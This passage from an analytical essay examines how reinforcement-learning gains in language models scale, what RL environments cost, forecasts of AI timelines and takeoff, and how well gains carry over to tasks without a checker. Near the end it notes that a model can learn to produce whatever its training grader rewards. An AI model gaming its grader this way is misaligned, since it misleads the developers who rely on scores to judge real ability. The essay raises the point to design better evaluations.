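If each training run levels off, but at a higher level than the last, progress depends on how quickly developers can supply new tasks and better base models. Suppose each new set of tasks raises that level by 10 points, and a run takes two months to achieve most of the gain. A developer that prepares a new set every six months gains about 20 points a year. Doubling its compute would shorten each run by a month but add little to the yearly gain. Preparing tasks twice as fast would raise the yearly gain to about 40 points.

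SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and credits 18 months of gains to post-training and more RL compute. If that is right, RL can keep raising performance for quite a while without a new base model. But OpenAI also changed its tasks and methods over those months and let its models reason for longer, so the gains don't show how much the extra RL compute would have achieved alone.

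RL tasks have become a major expense. Barber and Denain, in an Epoch AI newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Dwarkesh Patel explains the expense in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He describes RL as a way of making data, where a company uses compute to find correct rollouts and then trains the model on them. The model must already have some chance of success, so companies also pay experts for worked examples. By his account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, even one as ordinary as turning old documents into polished Word files.

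Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Making models bigger would not close this gap, because in the scaling formula he uses, even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss. But companies can afford this inefficiency because they train a model once and use it billions of times. A billion dollars' worth of environments, spread over ten billion sessions, costs ten cents per session.

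Longer tasks need longer rollouts, so each new capability may be expensive to use when it first appears, though Epoch AI found that such costs have fallen quickly.

It is less clear who could keep up. Rich companies can more easily afford to pay thousands of experts, but Patel argues that rivals can copy much of the resulting data by collecting a model's answers through its public interface. He cites an estimate that open models lag closed ones by four months, and takes this short lag as a sign that data drives progress, since training tricks would be harder to copy. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because methods also spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs.

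Compute budgets are little help in testing this. Epoch AI reasons that a company learning from the frontier should need fewer experiments and could put more of its research compute into final training runs. The Chinese company MiniMax fits this pattern, but its competitor Z.ai does not. With only three companies in the comparison, Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive.

A takeoff would probably be gradual as long as people have to write the tasks and checks. It could become sudden if AI systems learned to build good environments themselves, since that would remove the main bottleneck for many skills at once. Patel says the AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve the problem of learning from less data. Skills that depend on slow real-world feedback would still take time to learn.

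### If the ceiling stays put

With ScaleRL's exponent of about 1.9, a tenfold increase in compute takes a run from 10% of its possible gain to 90%, and a second tenfold increase takes it to 99.9%. If the whole gain is 30 points, the first increase adds 24 points, the second adds 3, and a third adds almost nothing. If changing the tasks, method or base model doesn't raise the ceiling, further progress has to come from pretraining, longer reasoning or some new approach.

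Users would then pay for improvements with each query. If a tenfold increase in inference adds 30 points, another 15 points would take about 3.2 times as many tokens, provided longer reasoning had not also reached a limit. Older capabilities would still get cheaper. Rivals could easily catch up in RL, because a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would be only 3 points behind once the leader reached 99.9%.

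If RL performance has a fixed ceiling, RL could not drive a takeoff, because methods that speed up training would only reach that ceiling sooner. A sudden jump could still happen if someone found a method that removed the ceiling, since companies would already own the chips to apply it at scale. A fixed ceiling seems unlikely for mathematics and code, since Khatri and colleagues raised theirs with a larger model, longer outputs and larger batches. It is more plausible in fields where nobody has a good way to score the results.

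### Forecasts of timelines and takeoff

Amodei's forecast is the most optimistic about the near future. In February 2026 he gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and about even odds that it would happen in one to three. He expected a smooth rise, and thought coding models were then making Anthropic's overall work 15% to 20% faster, up from about 5% six months earlier. The three-year window runs until early 2029, so it is too early to judge his even-odds forecast. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled fits the direction of his forecast, but not necessarily its timing.

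Whitfill and colleagues expect slower progress if compute growth slows. They measure progress by an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the system completes successfully 50% of the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, halving the growth rate of research and training compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Going from one-hour tasks to month-long tasks, which take about 167 working hours, requires 7.4 doublings. That would take a little over four years at the 2019–2025 pace and more than eight and a half years at half that pace. Using OpenAI's compute projections, they expect AI to reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

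The model assumes that compute for experiments, rather than research labor, limits progress, so it excludes the kind of acceleration that METR now attributes mostly to AI assistance. The test of the link between compute and time horizon used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, which differ in pretraining, so it provides little evidence about RL.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its estimates in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By mid-2026, the group estimated in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that progress was at 70% to 90% of the pace in its fast scenario, *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027.

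The update also includes a simple calculation in which one of the forecasters estimates that AI already makes programmers twice as fast, that the speedup beyond 1× doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The speedup beyond 1× would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If weaker returns to RL stretched the doubling time to ten months, it would take 42 months.

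Neither group models RL separately from pretraining. The AI Futures model adds the same number of capability points for every tenfold increase in training compute, although the update calls it "increasingly fraught" to treat that compute as a single quantity. Moving compute from pretraining to RL would not change the model's forecast, but in the chess experiments the split between the two affected the final score. One of the forecasters also thinks that modeling data more fully would lengthen timelines a bit.

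Time is another limit on a sudden takeoff. The update now includes the time needed to train a new model with improved methods, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report arguing that limits on parallel work could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI automates research. RL on long tasks has such a limit because more chips allow more rollouts at once but don't make a month-long experiment finish sooner.

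### Whether gains carry over to tasks without a checker

All four cases describe returns on tasks that can be scored. Amodei said his one real uncertainty, even over long periods, was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery or writing a novel. He was almost sure AI would learn to do such tasks, because Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from verifiable tasks to others.

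*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) suggests that gains from RL in one environment can partly carry over to similar ones. It trained a model to predict how a computer environment responds to an agent's actions. The RL stage used only data from a command-line terminal. Within 100 steps, the score rose by 14.2 points on the terminal, 11.8 on search, 11.5 on software engineering and 5.0 on a standard interface for calling tools. The gains outside the terminal were therefore 35% to 83% as large as the gain on it. But all four are text-based computer environments, so the result provides little evidence about transfer to writing or scientific judgment.

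Transfer also depends on the starting model. Cheng and colleagues used RL to train a Qwen model and a Google Gemma 3 model on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding code to the training data improved coding but not everything else.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests the question most directly by varying the training prompts and the source of the reward independently. Neither choice had much effect on performance in mathematics and code. Training on chat prompts with a learned reward model worked nearly as well as training on mathematics with a verifier. Performance on open-ended tasks improved considerably only with the reward model, and it improved more when the prompts were more open-ended. With a verifier, gains on these tasks levelled off regardless of the prompts.

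This is evidence against relying on mathematics and code to improve everything else. It doesn't refute Amodei, who expects generalization from a much broader mix of tasks. The experiments also used short, single-turn answers without extended reasoning. The results suggest training on open-ended work with a learned grader, but such graders usually learn from human preferences, and Silver and Sutton would expect human judgment to limit them too. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) warns that models trained without a verifier tend to write fluent but poor text, and tries to learn a reward that recognizes expert writing.

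Poor transfer would also limit a takeoff. Suppose checkable work takes up 60% of the time spent on AI research, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. If the other 40% takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up only 2.2-fold. Even instant checkable work would raise that only to 2.5-fold. AI research could therefore accelerate fairly modestly even if returns on coding were steep.

### Measurements that would tell the cases apart

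A developer could distinguish these cases by testing models saved at several points during RL, over at least a hundredfold range of compute.

| Measurement | Steep log-linear | Shallow log-linear | Rising ceiling | Fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per tenfold increase in RL, at equal output length | Large and steady | Small and steady | Shrinks during a run, recovers after a change of tasks or base model | Shrinks and does not recover |
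| Fitted ceiling | Out of range | Out of range | Moves up | Stays within the margin of error |
| Pass@k at large k | Could rise or stay flat | Could rise or stay flat | Rises if new tasks add abilities | Flat or falling |

If a tenfold increase in RL compute raises a model's score by 15 points with no limit on output length, but by only 5 points with a fixed number of tokens, two thirds of the gain depends on longer outputs, which make each query more expensive. Testing at several fixed output lengths would show whether that share changes as RL compute grows.

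To test whether changing the tasks or the base model moves the ceiling, a developer has to train until the score flattens both before and after the change. Given ScaleRL's margin of error, a difference of less than about 2 points between the two plateaus would be weak evidence that the ceiling had moved.

Pass@k at large k helps show why a ceiling moved. If new tasks raise pass@1 but leave pass@256 unchanged, RL has mainly made existing abilities more reliable. Running this test on a model with 35 billion active parameters would take about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, assuming 256 attempts at each of 1,000 problems and an average of 20,000 tokens per attempt. That is roughly 0.1% of the earlier compute estimate for MAI-Thinking-1's science run.

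Measuring transfer requires tests in fields the developer kept out of RL, including some without an automatic checker. Human experts should grade those answers, since a model can learn to produce what its training grader rewards, and they should not know which model wrote each answer. If mathematics improves by 20 points and an untrained field by 5, a quarter of the gain has carried over. Amodei's comparison with GPT-2 implies that this fraction should rise as companies train on more kinds of task.
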